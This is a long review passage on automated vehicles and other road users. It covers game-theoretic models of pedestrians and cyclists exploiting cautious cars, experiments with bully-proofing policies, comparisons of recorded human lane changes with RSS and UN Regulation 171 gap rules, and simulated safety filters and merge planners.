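Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) is the best-known application to automated cars. It models crossing the road as a game of chicken. According to *Driving Change*, an account from his university, UC Santa Cruz, the pedestrian in the model yields to a conventional car but asserts priority over a self-driving one.

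The difference comes from what the pedestrian believes about the driver. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a shorter account of the work, Millard-Ball says that pedestrians usually yield even where they have right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. With the payoffs above, a pedestrian should wait if the chance of the car failing to stop is more than $1/C$. Bad human drivers unintentionally create a threat that benefits careful ones. A reliable automated car removes the threat, as long as it is far enough away to brake.

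Millard-Ball applies the same argument to cyclists, who could ride in the middle of the lane, and to automated cars, which could cut in front of each other because the other would brake. In his view, cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could welcome streets where pedestrians have the advantage.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, reach a similar result for a cyclist who meets a car. In their model, an automated car does better by stopping whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides on. With a human driver, the equilibrium is mixed. The driver goes about 2.7% of the time and the cyclist about 6.3%, which implies that both go in about one encounter in 590. In their simulations, collisions became rarer as the share of automated cars rose, because the readiness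 to stop that makes these cars easy to exploit also prevents crashes.

Their percentages show a weakness of mixed equilibria as a guide to behaviour. The cyclist goes more than twice as often as the driver, despite having much more to lose in a collision. This can happen because each party's chance of going must leave the other indifferent between going and yielding, so it depends on what the other would lose in a collision. Few real cyclists are likely to reason this way.

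Millard-Ball's prediction also depends on pedestrians knowing which cars will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that he acknowledges people may be unable to tell automated cars from others while the technology is spreading. Suppose human drivers fail to stop 2% of the time, automated cars always stop, and $C$ is 100. Pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart should keep waiting until more than half of all cars are automated. If $C$ were a million, even a small minority of human drivers would make them wait.

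With that much to lose, pedestrians would also have to believe that an automated car fails to notice them less than once in a million encounters. Very few people could have grounds to believe that. Pedestrians who step out anyway are probably relying on experience or habit instead of weighing the odds, and they could step out long before the odds justified it. Signs identifying automated cars would help them learn which cars stop.

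### When both parties hesitate

In the simple game, an encounter ends at no cost to either party if both yield. On a real road, somebody still has to go. Suppose instead that the two parties keep playing, with no cost for delay, until at least one of them goes. In the symmetric equilibrium, each goes with probability $2/(C+1)$ per round. When $C$ is 100, that probability is about 2%, and one encounter in 100 ends in a collision. Each party's expected payoff is −1.

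The car gets exactly that if it always yields. Its disadvantage in the simple game therefore depends heavily on the assumption that mutual hesitation is harmless and final. If the parties have to settle the matter, the cautious car does no worse than it would in an evenly matched contest, although it still does worse than a car that gets its fair share of turns.

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, developed a version in which hesitation costs time. In their model, called sequential chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point along lines divided into squares. On every turn, each moves either one square (slow) or two (fast), and both choose at once. If the car is $y$ squares away and the pedestrian $x$ squares away at turn $t$, the value of their position is

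$$W_t(y,x) = \mathrm{Eq}\begin{pmatrix} W_{t+1}(y-1,\,x-1) & W_{t+1}(y-1,\,x-2) \\ W_{t+1}(y-2,\,x-1) & W_{t+1}(y-2,\,x-2) \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the car's choices and the columns are the pedestrian's, so each entry is the value of the position that follows from one pair of choices. $\mathrm{Eq}$ is their expected payoffs at the equilibrium of that small game. A computer calculates the values backwards from the final positions, where someone has arrived or the two have collided.

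As the two get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down on the next turn. If one slows and the other doesn't, it is clear which will pass first, and both can then move fast. But the chance that neither has slowed never falls to zero. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal of intent, optimal behaviour must include some probability of a collision. They take this as a reason to give vehicles other ways of signalling.

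The model's main unknown is how many seconds of delay a person would accept to avoid a collision. Camara and Fox review attempts to measure it. When pairs of volunteers walked towards each other in a laboratory, only 11% of their actions departed from the model's best-fitting predictions, but they acted as if they would accept about three seconds of delay to avoid a collision. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit participants, the estimate was close to infinite. The form of the model fits both, but the estimated delay depends greatly on the setting.

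In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test with a real automated vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to take small steps that slowed them by a similar ratio. The vehicle chose its speed using sequential chicken with a collision cost of 100 seconds. The volunteers knew that a passenger could cut the power at any moment.

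Pedestrians won 57% of the contested situations and the vehicle 43%. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each loss and further away after each win, which pushes the result towards an even split, so these figures don't show how often such a vehicle would win on a street. The volunteers again acted as if a collision were as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the low speed, trust in the passenger, and discomfort at a near miss could all help explain this.

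The passenger made three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said afterwards they were deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection. Three incidents are very few, but they fit the prediction that some people push harder when they know something will stop the vehicle.

Programming a car to risk hitting people would be unacceptable even if it kept traffic moving. Camara and Fox call it unethical and point out that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They propose replacing a rare collision with a smaller, more frequent penalty, such as the discomfort of a vehicle coming close. In the simple game, if the worst outcome were only as bad as losing three turns, each party would go a third of the time, and both would go, and incur the penalty, in one encounter in nine. An envelope could allow a slow, close approach, but Camara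 and Fox consider the legality of even small deliberate penalties unclear.

### Priority rules

Most drivers settle who goes first by following a rule, without threatening anyone. Suppose a traffic light gives each party priority half the time. The party with a red light expects the other to go, so its payoff is $-1$ if it yields and $-C$ if it goes. The party with a green light expects the other to yield, so its payoff is 1 if it goes and 0 if it yields. Neither gains by disobeying the light. When both obey, neither risks a collision and each averages a payoff of zero, which is better than the mixed equilibrium.

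Conventions such as "first to arrive goes first" can settle who goes without a traffic light. They cast doubt on the premise that no rule changes what the other road user does, and they remove most hesitation. But both sides have to share the convention. Hammond and colleagues gave two language models driving rules from different countries. One model's rule was to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other's was to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training.

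A car that everyone knows will yield also weakens the convention. In the traffic-light example, the convention holds because the party with a red light expects the other to go. If that party knows the car will stop even on green, going has a payoff of +1 instead of $-C$. Self-interest then no longer supports the convention, which has to rely on law, cameras or good manners. Many people follow priority rules out of habit or a sense of fairness, so the convention may survive quite a few cautious cars.

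### Deterring bullies

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when people discover that a car will back down. Their volunteers played an online game in which a human-driven car and a self-driving car arrived at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. The closer car had right of way. Each volunteer played 20 rounds, and each round paid 13 cents, less one cent for every two seconds the volunteer took to cross.

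With 18 volunteers, the self-driving car followed the priority rule but reversed off the bridge if the volunteer drove on anyway. With another 37, it did the same until the volunteer bullied it, then punished them in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it. If they behaved fairly in that round, it went back to cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues wanted a punishment that cost the car as little as possible. They adapted an idea from game theory called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a policy first and the other responds as well as they can. The car's punishment policy solves

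$$\max_{\pi_A:\ V_B(\pi_A,\,M(\pi_A))\ \le\ \theta} V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A))$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the car's policy, $M(\pi_A)$ is the human's best response to it, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ are their payoffs. The car maximizes its own payoff while keeping the human's at or below $\theta$. With $\theta$ set at two cents, the car blocked the bridge for 18 seconds and then crossed. Without the cap, its best policy was always to bully the human.

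Eight of the 55 volunteers never bullied the car. All 16 bullies who faced no punishment did it again, while 14 of the 31 who faced punishment stopped after one attempt. The difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). Most of the 17 who carried on despite punishment stopped within a few rounds.

The unpunished group is direct evidence for the argument about exploitation. A clear priority rule was in force, and people broke it repeatedly once they learned that the car would give way. Many knew they were taking advantage, since only 32% described their own driving as fair, compared with 73% in the punished group. But people might bully the car much less on real streets, because the game rewarded hurrying, nobody could get hurt, and no other driver was watching.

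The eight who never bullied challenge the premise that people always pick the best payoff, though some may not have discovered that they could bully. Limited reasoning can also keep people from the best payoff. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes models in which a person thinks only a few steps ahead about what others will do, and notes that many experiments have found such models more accurate than equilibrium theories. A driver who never considers how a filter works can't plan around it, but exploiting a car that always yields takes very little reasoning, as Cooper's volunteers showed by learning to do it within a few rounds.

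The threat of punishment in a later encounter deters a bully only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from bullying. In chicken, bullying turns a payoff of −1 into +1, a gain worth two lost turns. If the bully is certain to meet the same car in the next contest, a penalty slightly above two is enough. If there is only one chance in ten of meeting a car that remembers them, the penalty has to exceed 20. A large fleet that shared records could raise that chance, but it would have to identify individual drivers or pedestrians. Blocking a real road for 18 seconds would also punish everyone queuing behind.

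The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the blocking and the horn, which the car sounded when someone bullied it and throughout the punishment round. Cooper and colleagues found in informal trials that people didn't understand the car's behaviour without the horn. They leave open how such a policy would work alongside a real car's safety features.

### Going while the other can still stop

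The punishing car took the bridge when the human driver had time to wait, so the car could claim the space without making a crash likely. This casts doubt on the premise that a safety filter must make the car yield whenever the other party wants to go. An envelope can let the car commit to going as long as the other party can still stop.

A car that approaches a crossing at 8 m/s, responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 9.3 m to stop. Once it is closer than that, it can no longer yield by braking, and a pedestrian at the kerb who sees this should wait. The car has made Schelling's commitment by keeping its speed. A pedestrian who steps out slightly earlier commits to crossing while the car can still stop, so the car has to. Whoever commits first has the advantage, and a priority rule helps by settling who may commit first.

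The envelope's worst-case assumption determines whether the car may compete in this way. If the guarantee has to cover a pedestrian who might step out at any moment, the car must slow down well before the crossing. If the guarantee assumes that people who can stop will do so, the car may keep going, but the guarantee no longer covers someone looking at a phone.

RSS makes the second kind of assumption about drivers, which helps a car commit first at a junction with reasonable gaps in the traffic. This assumption helps much less in a dense motorway merge, because few gaps give the following driver enough room to stop.

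## Recorded human driving compared with formal and legal safe distances

Human drivers join dense motorways every day through gaps that RSS would forbid. Several research teams have run formal checks on recordings of real traffic, and a good deal of ordinary driving fails them. Where the studies also report what happened next, a driver usually slowed down a little.

### Replaying roundabout encounters

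Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, replayed 15 recorded encounters between two cars at an uncontrolled roundabout, all of which had ended safely. In each, they treated one car as self-driving and the other as human-driven. If the human-driven car entered the set of states from which a collision might follow, the safety check classified the encounter as unsafe and a safety controller took over the self-driving car.

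They compared three ways of computing that set, all based on reachability analysis. The standard method assumes, as in the Isaacs equation, that the other driver will do anything the car can physically do to cause a crash. It flagged all 15 encounters. The second method uses a learned forecast of the other car's path to narrow the range of behaviour it guards against, and it flagged nine. Their own method, which also estimates whether the other driver is willing to make room, flagged four.

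In their model, the other driver is either a follower, who accommodates the self-driving car's plan, or a leader, who expects the self-driving car to do the accommodating. The driver chooses among 200 possible patterns of acceleration, each two seconds long. A follower chooses pattern $\pi$ with probability

$$P(\pi \mid \text{follower}) \propto e^{\beta Q(\pi,\,\pi_r)}$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the self-driving car's current plan, and $Q$ measures how well $\pi$ would suit the driver given that plan, using preferences learned from driving data. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably the driver picks the best pattern. The formula for a leader is the same except that $Q$ is calculated using the response to $\pi$ that best suits the self-driving car, in place of $\pi_r$.

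The self-driving car starts by assuming that the other driver is equally likely to be a leader or a follower. At each step it finds the pattern that best matches what the other car has just done, and updates the odds using Bayes' rule. Suppose a follower is six times as likely as a leader to brake gently at this point. If the other car brakes gently, the probability that its driver is a follower rises from 50% to 86%. A second, equally strong observation would raise it to 97%.

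The new odds then change the unsafe set. Tian and colleagues compute a separate unsafe set in advance for each acceleration pattern. During the encounter, the car combines these sets in order from the most to the least likely pattern, until the included patterns have a total probability of at least 90%. As the car becomes more confident that it has met a follower, the patterns in which the other driver speeds up become less likely and drop out, which would not happen if the threshold were 100%.

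In one encounter, the human driver stopped six metres away to yield. The safety controller also stopped the self-driving car under the first two methods, so neither car moved. The third method detected that the other driver was yielding and let the self-driving car go.

This is early work, presented at a workshop, and the sample is tiny. The fall from 15 flagged encounters to four is too large to put down to chance, but the fall from nine to four may not be. Even if the four were all among the nine, the two methods would differ on only five encounters, and all five would favour the same method by chance about one time in 16.

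The experiment also hardly tested whether the new method misses real dangers, because it included none, so a check that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly. Tian and colleagues point out that the shortest time to collision averaged 2.4 seconds in the four flagged encounters, and they regard anything under two seconds as dangerous. The four may therefore have been fairly close calls, but without the same figure for the other 11, it is hard to know whether the method flagged the closest ones. The human driver was a replayed recording and couldn't react when the safety controller stopped the other car, so the test can't show how people would respond to the filter.

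The smaller set comes with a weaker guarantee. It leaves out up to a tenth of the driver behavior the model predicts, and it depends on the driver staying close to the predicted path. A driver who eases off and then changes their mind could fall outside the set.

### Lane changes on a Tennessee motorway

For *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) drove six cars in live traffic along a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville for a week in autumn 2024. All six had driver-assistance systems that could change lanes under a driver's supervision, although one system would not do so on that road. In some tests, one car changed lanes while another of the team's cars drove close behind in the lane it was entering.

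The team recorded 692 lane changes, some manual and some assisted. In 161 of them, another of the team's cars was less than 100 m behind in the target lane. Only three car models, labelled A, B and C, produced enough data to analyse the gaps.

They compared each gap, measured when the car began to move sideways, with the minimum in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). UNECE is the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards for the European Union, Japan and many other countries, and this regulation covers systems that help a driver who remains responsible. The United States does not apply it, so the cars broke no rule. If the car changing lanes travels at speed $v$ and a faster car approaches from behind at $v_r$, the minimum gap is

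$$s = (v_r - v)\,t + \frac{(v_r - v)^2}{2b} + v \cdot (1\text{ second})$$

The approaching driver is assumed to start braking after $t = 1.4$ seconds, at $b = 3$ m/s². The first two terms give how much the gap shrinks before the cars' speeds match, and the last term leaves one second of travel between them.

At equal speeds only the last term remains, so the minimum at 25 m/s is 25 m, about a third of the 78 m that RSS required behind the automated car in the worked merge. If the car behind is 5 m/s faster, the regulation requires 36 m, while RSS with the same illustrative values requires 120 m.

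Even by this much milder standard, Mattas and colleagues found that human drivers and assistance systems started lane changes with too little room behind them. Car C met the minimum more often than Car A or Car B.

They also measured how hard the driver behind braked in the assisted lane changes. Only one of these, by Car A, made that driver brake harder than 3 m/s², which is rare on a motorway. People in the cars said at the time that it was unsafe, and the team decided not to try it again. In the others, the driver behind slowed moderately or hardly at all.

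Drivers often braked less than expected from the gap alone, and less than a simulation of an attentive driver predicted. Mattas and colleagues attribute this to a known habit of tolerating a short gap for a while after somebody moves in, then gradually restoring the distance. This adjustment is the final phase of the merge that Goto and Eder describe.

The drivers behind were members of the research team, though, and were in contact with the other cars, so they may have been readier than ordinary drivers to expect someone to move in. To get clean data, the team also kept only lane changes with a single sideways movement. They mention that this removed manual lane changes in which the driver moved over in steps, "negotiating" for space. The analysis therefore leaves out many of the most relevant human lane changes.

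A fourth system, in car D, gives some support to the claim that automated cars can drive assertively within limits. It completed its lane changes in about five seconds, while most of the others took seven or more, and it seemed designed to move promptly once it classified a gap as safe. None of the drivers or passengers complained about this. But the data were too limited to show how much room it left for the car behind.

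### Traffic rules checked against recordings

Earlier studies used written traffic law as the standard and covered many more drivers. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German motorway rules into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, next or eventually. They checked recordings of one merge in Germany and another in China against these rules. They counted a gap as safe if the driver behind, given one second to react, could stop in time when the car in front braked suddenly.

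In both the German and Chinese recordings, about one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind. Drivers followed the car ahead too closely only about 8% of the time in the German recording and 4% in the Chinese one. Drivers might accept a short gap during a lane change and then lengthen it, which would explain the lower rates for following, but Esterle and colleagues did not track individual pairs of cars to check.

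Their count of violations depends on the one-second reaction time they added to the formula. They found many more violations than an earlier study and attribute the difference to this reaction time. They also say that further work is needed to identify false alarms.

The same drivers often violated the safe-distance formula when changing lanes, but they nearly always took turns when merging. German law has a zipper rule, under which cars from an ending lane and cars from the continuing lane should merge alternately. About 1% of the vehicles in the German recording and a little over 2% in the Chinese one broke this rule.

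*No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of Chinese motorways, including congested stretches, to measure how much room drivers leave when changing lanes, because Chinese law does not specify an exact distance. When a car was less than 30 m behind in the new lane, most drivers moved in 14 to 20 m ahead of it. The car behind usually decelerated at an average of less than 0.35 m/s², which its passengers would barely notice.

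If both cars were travelling at 10 m/s, Regulation 171 would require a gap of 10 m, while RSS, with the values from the worked merge, would require 23 m. A 14 m gap would satisfy the regulation but not RSS. Ordinary lane changes in slow traffic can therefore comfortably meet Regulation 171 and still fail the RSS check.

Chinese law is more exact about following distance. In Yu and colleagues' formalisation, drivers must keep more than 50 m from the car ahead at speeds up to 100 km/h, and more than 100 m at higher speeds. Many drivers broke this rule in congestion, including one who followed 8 m behind another car at 70 km/h, a gap of about 0.4 seconds.

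Drivers keep their distance rather better on American city and suburban roads. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, checked a large dataset published by the driverless-car company Waymo against the three-second rule, common advice to stay three seconds behind the car ahead. Just over half of drivers kept to it strictly, and most of the rest fell only slightly short. The method also counts drivers with nobody close ahead as complying, so the share must have been lower among those who were following someone.

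### What the rules let a designer assume

The distance in Regulation 171 is short because the regulation assumes that the driver behind will notice the lane change and brake at a moderate 3 m/s², and that the car moving in won't brake sharply. If the system plans to slow down during the lane change, UNECE requires the calculation to allow for that and normally limits the braking to 2 m/s². RSS, by contrast, assumes that the car moving in may have to make an emergency stop at any moment.

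The regulation can also allow a smaller gap when the car has shown its intentions. The car must normally indicate for at least three seconds before crossing the line. If it has had the approaching car in full view for at least a second while moving sideways towards the line, the assumed delay before that driver brakes falls from 1.4 to 0.4 seconds, presumably because the driver has already had a second to see what is happening. This shortens the required gap from 36 to 31 m when the car behind is 5 m/s faster, but makes no difference at equal speeds.

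Other parts of the regulation are less helpful to a car that needs to negotiate. A lane change should aim to be one continuous movement, which is hard to reconcile with drifting to the line and waiting to see whether other drivers make room. When the system proposes a lane change and the driver confirms it, the system should also aim not to make anyone behind slow down unless the traffic makes this necessary, as a dense merge seems to.

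When the car detects no vehicle behind it, the regulation requires the system to assume the worst case, that a car is approaching from just beyond sensor range at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road where 130 km/h is allowed, a car travelling at 90 km/h would need a rear sensor range of about 50 m before changing lanes. At 60 km/h it would need about 87 m. A car that has slowed down on the slip road while looking for a gap therefore needs longer-range rear sensors than one that has kept up its speed.

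Merging still requires cooperation under these milder assumptions. The regulation sets no fixed gap to the car ahead during a lane change, but suppose the merging car leaves one second there as well. At 25 m/s, it would need 55 m, including its own length, while the average gap in the worked example is 45 m.

Two other standards deal with what a designer may expect of other road users. UN Regulation 157 requires cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in, but only if the cut-in leaves a minimum amount of time, so the requirement excludes cut-ins that are too abrupt. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an engineering association, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model has to make about others, such as how hard they may brake, but doesn't set the values.

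In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that UNECE's vehicle-standards forum had approved a broader UN regulation for fully automated cars, which requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human. The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A parallel global regulation includes the United States, but *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, says each country must bring such a regulation into its own rules.

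GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records the discussions on its page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). By its account, the new regulation relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's own documented argument that the car is safe, called a safety case, and on monitoring cars in service. Manufacturers would then have considerable freedom to choose their assumptions about other drivers, but would have to defend them.

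### Duties not to obstruct

A car that waits indefinitely for a provably safe gap may break rules against impeding traffic. German law, following an international convention, forbids drivers to "travel so slowly as to impede the flow of traffic" without good reason. UNECE requires assistance systems to aim to avoid disrupting traffic, as far as safety allows. Neither rule includes a numerical limit, so a designer who must choose between them and an exact safety distance will probably favour the distance.

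A duty not to disrupt traffic can also discourage merging, since every driver who makes room has to slow down. The British government raised this problem in April 2026, while countries were drafting guidance for the new UN regulation. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), it proposed that normal interactions in which others have to adapt their speed, such as joining from a slip road, should not count as unreasonable disruption. An automated car could then merge in ways that require others to make room without putting its manufacturer in breach.

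Asking other drivers to make room is different from relying on them to do it. The convention's definition of giving way, which Esterle and colleagues quote, forbids making drivers with priority change speed or direction abruptly, so it seems to allow a merge that makes them slow gently. But if a driver in the continuing lane ignores the zipper rule, the merging driver may not force their way in, and German courts have often split the blame after a collision. A designer can reasonably expect most drivers to make room at a zipper merge, but still has to plan for those who don't.

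### Whether human practice should set the standard

The rules and formulas give widely different safe distances between two cars. The table compares them with both cars travelling at 25 m/s. The first row applies to the car behind during a lane change, and the next two apply to ordinary following.

| Rule | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | 25 |
| Chinese motorway rule, up to 100 km/h | 50 |
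| American three-second advice | 75 |
| RSS with the values from the worked merge | 78 |

The evidence could mean that the longer distances are too strict. People break them constantly, and the drivers behind mostly respond with gentle braking. Many of the short gaps may also last only a few seconds. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that bending the rules slightly helps keep traffic flowing, and that automated cars that ignore this can disrupt it. They measured how much people bend the rules but did not test whether this improves traffic flow.

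The other reading is that people take a small risk each time and usually avoid a crash. A one-second gap is enough for an emergency stop only if the driver behind reacts within a second and brakes as hard as the car in front. Many drivers would fail to do that, but they rarely find out because the car that has just moved in rarely has to stop suddenly.

None of these recordings is large enough to decide between the two readings. Mattas and colleagues report no collisions in their 161 lane changes with a car close behind. If those lane changes are treated as a random sample, the result is still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 2%. Researchers would need about three million such lane changes without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Even then, they would have to analyse short gaps separately from long ones.

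A risk too small for one driver to notice adds up across a fleet. If one in a million merges into a short gap ended in a collision, a driver who made four such merges a day would have a collision about once every 700 years, while a fleet that made a million a day would average one a day.

The same number of merges by human drivers would produce just as many collisions, so the number of collisions alone doesn't justify holding the fleet to a stricter standard. But one company would be responsible for all of the fleet's collisions, and software repeats its mistakes. Mattas and colleagues note that car A's system behaves so consistently that it probably makes the same harsh lane change on public roads, whereas a person who frightened themselves that way might be more careful next time.

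Yu and colleagues went furthest in basing the standard on how people actually drive. They took 14 m as the legal minimum for a lane change because most drivers left at least that much and the car behind hardly slowed. When they checked a recording from the same dataset against their thresholds, they found few lane-change violations, as expected given that the lane-change threshold came from that dataset. If most of the recorded drivers had tailgated, this method would have produced a rule that permits tailgating.

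The new UN regulation's competent-driver standard avoids part of this problem, because a competent driver may keep more distance than a typical one. But somebody has to decide what a competent driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 that manufacturers explain how they applied the standard, either by comparing the car with a model of a reference driver or by describing how the car is expected to behave. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard with cars that keep different distances.

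Recorded driving is more useful for setting the assumptions in a formula than for deciding how much risk is acceptable. It can show how often drivers make room, how soon they react when a car moves in and how long they tolerate a short gap. It is a poor guide to how hard they could brake in an emergency, because ordinary merges hardly ever require hard braking. RSS distances, however, depend heavily on the assumed braking of the driver behind. Tests of emergency braking could narrow the range of plausible values. Regulators would still have to decide whether a merging car must be ready for an emergency stop in its first few seconds in the lane, and they largely accepted that it need not be when they set a one-second gap in Regulation 171.

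## Simulated merges and crossings

Simulated drivers, unlike recorded ones, can react to what the car does, so researchers can change what a guarantee assumes or allows and see whether the car gets through more often.

### Narrowing the assumptions as evidence arrives

Hu studies a belief-space filter, which shrinks the other party's set of possible actions in the Isaacs equation as the car learns who that party is. In the simulated example, a car approaches a person crossing the road. The car doesn't know whether the person is a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards, or a Segway rider, who can move at up to 8 m/s in one direction. It also doesn't know which of nine points along the roadside the person is heading for.

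The car assigns a probability to each of these possibilities and updates it with Bayes' rule whenever it observes a movement. When a probability falls below a threshold, the filter stops guarding against actions that only that possibility would allow. In the pedestrian-or-Segway example, the threshold is 20%. Suppose the car starts with even odds and sees a slow step that is three times as likely from a pedestrian. The probability of a Segway falls to 25%, and a second such step takes it to 10%. This is below the threshold, so the filter now only has to allow for the person moving up to 2 m in the next second instead of 8 m.

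The safety calculation includes this learning. If $z$ combines the physical state $x$ with the belief, the Isaacs equation becomes

$$V(z) = \min\left\{ g(x),\ \max_{u^e \in U^e}\ \min_{u^o \in \hat U^o(z)}\ V\big(F(z, u^e, u^o)\big) \right\}$$

The set $\hat U^o(z)$ contains the actions open to every type of person the car has not yet ruled out. The function $F$ gives the next physical state and the next belief, so the calculation accounts for what the car will have learned by each later moment. The car may therefore keep going for now if it would find out in time whether it needs to stop.

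The example has 18 variables, far too many to solve on a grid, so Hu trained a neural network to estimate $V$, using a simulated opponent that was learning to cause failures at the same time. In 1,000 random encounters with such an opponent, the car avoided a collision and stayed on the road 94.3% of the time, and it completed its task within ten seconds 99.8% of the time. With a filter trained in the same way on physical states alone, the car stayed safe 77.7% of the time and completed its task in time 37.6% of the time.

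The low completion rate fits the claim that fixed worst-case assumptions stop a car from making progress. The low safety rate is harder to explain, because an exact worst-case filter should not be less safe than one that guards against fewer actions. Training errors may be the cause, or some encounters may have begun where no action was safe against the wider set of actions. The experiment compares two trained networks, so an exact worst-case filter might have done better than the one Hu tested.

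The opponent also learned to deceive the car by keeping the car's belief split almost evenly between pedestrian and Segway rider. This may work because the update rule centers a pedestrian's expected velocity on zero, the middle of the pedestrian range, and a Segway rider's on 4 m/s. If the two distributions have the same spread, a person moving at 2 m/s fits both equally well, so the car's belief doesn't change and it has to keep guarding against the person suddenly moving at 8 m/s.

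A more dangerous trick would be to move slowly until the car rules out a Segway, then speed up. The proof that the filter is safe holds only if the filter still guards against the person's actual movement at all times, and this trick would break that condition.

Because the condition can fail, Hu measures how often the whole system does. The method is conformal prediction, which turns a count of failures in random trials into a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Hu draws $N$ starting situations from those the filter classifies as safe, simulates ten seconds of each and counts the failures, $k$. The certified failure rate is then the smallest $\epsilon$ that satisfies

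$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate were $\epsilon$. Hu set $\beta$ at one in 100,000, so a filter with a failure rate above the certified one would have at most that chance of passing.

Of 20,000 simulated encounters, 438 ended in failure, which certified the filter as safe in at least 97.34% of cases. In 475 of the encounters, the person did something the filter had stopped guarding against, and 338 of these ended in failure, compared with 100 of the other 19,525.

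Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the car was likely to misjudge the person, and certified the filter only for the rest. The classifier rejected just under 5% of situations. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000, and the certified safety level rose to 99.21%. Without the classifier, a much larger safety margin everywhere achieved only 98.7%. In rejected situations, the car has to use a more cautious filter or hand control to a human driver, which may be difficult when someone is already stepping into the road.

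The certificate covers encounters with one fixed opponent. Hu expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures, which is plausible but unproven. The method also assumes that the filter's actions don't change the overall pattern of encounters. This seriously limits its use for negotiation, because a car negotiates by changing what the other party does. Hu points to newer versions of conformal prediction that allow for such changes.

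A failure rate of up to 0.79% is also not low by road standards, since it could mean as many as 7,900 failures in a million encounters. But few people on real roads are trying to cause a crash, so the rate there could be much lower.

### Predicting how others will respond

A driver who creeps forward is waiting for others to react and also prompting them to. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that predicts how others would react to each movement it considers. Many planners instead predict where everyone else will go and then look for a path between them, so they don't account for the possibility that someone will make room.

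The new planner generates many candidate movements by randomly varying its current plan. For each one, a neural network that learned from real traffic produces several possible futures, step by step, in which the other drivers respond to that movement. From these futures the planner estimates the probability of a collision. It adds a cost for this risk to the costs of leaving the intended path and driving at the wrong speed. The new plan is a weighted average of the candidates, in which candidate $i$, with total cost $S_i$, has weight

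$$w_i \propto e^{-S_i/\beta}$$

Lower-cost candidates therefore receive more weight, especially when $\beta$ is small. The car carries out the first step of the plan, then repeats the process.

The car tends to test other drivers' intentions, although the method doesn't explicitly reward this. If the car edges firmly towards a gap, the other driver soon either yields or carries on in the predicted futures. Hanging back leaves both possible for longer, so the other car's likely positions cover more of the road. This raises the estimated risk of hanging back, so the planner favours the small advance.

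Mustafa and colleagues tested the planner on three manoeuvres, running 20 simulations of each with other drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. They compared it with four alternatives that used the same neural network and way of choosing a plan, but each lacked part of the new method.

| Planner | Adjacent lane: merged | On-ramp: collided | On-ramp: merge time (s) | Left turn: collided | Left turn: deadlocked |
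|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner | 75% | 0% | 8.3 | 0% | 5% |
| Predicts first, then plans | 37.5% | 10% | 11.5 | 5% | 15% |
| Predicts responses to its previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 7.8 | 5% | 10% |
| Considers only the likeliest response | 62.5% | 20% | 7.5 | 10% | 20% |
| Keeps the odds of each future fixed | 56.25% | 15% | 9.1 | 10% | 30% |

The planner that predicted other drivers' motion before planning its own was the slowest to merge from the ramp and still collided in 10% of runs. The three planners that predicted other drivers' responses less fully were too optimistic and collided in 15% to 25% of runs. A planner that accounts for drivers who may make room is therefore dangerous unless it also allows for drivers who won't.

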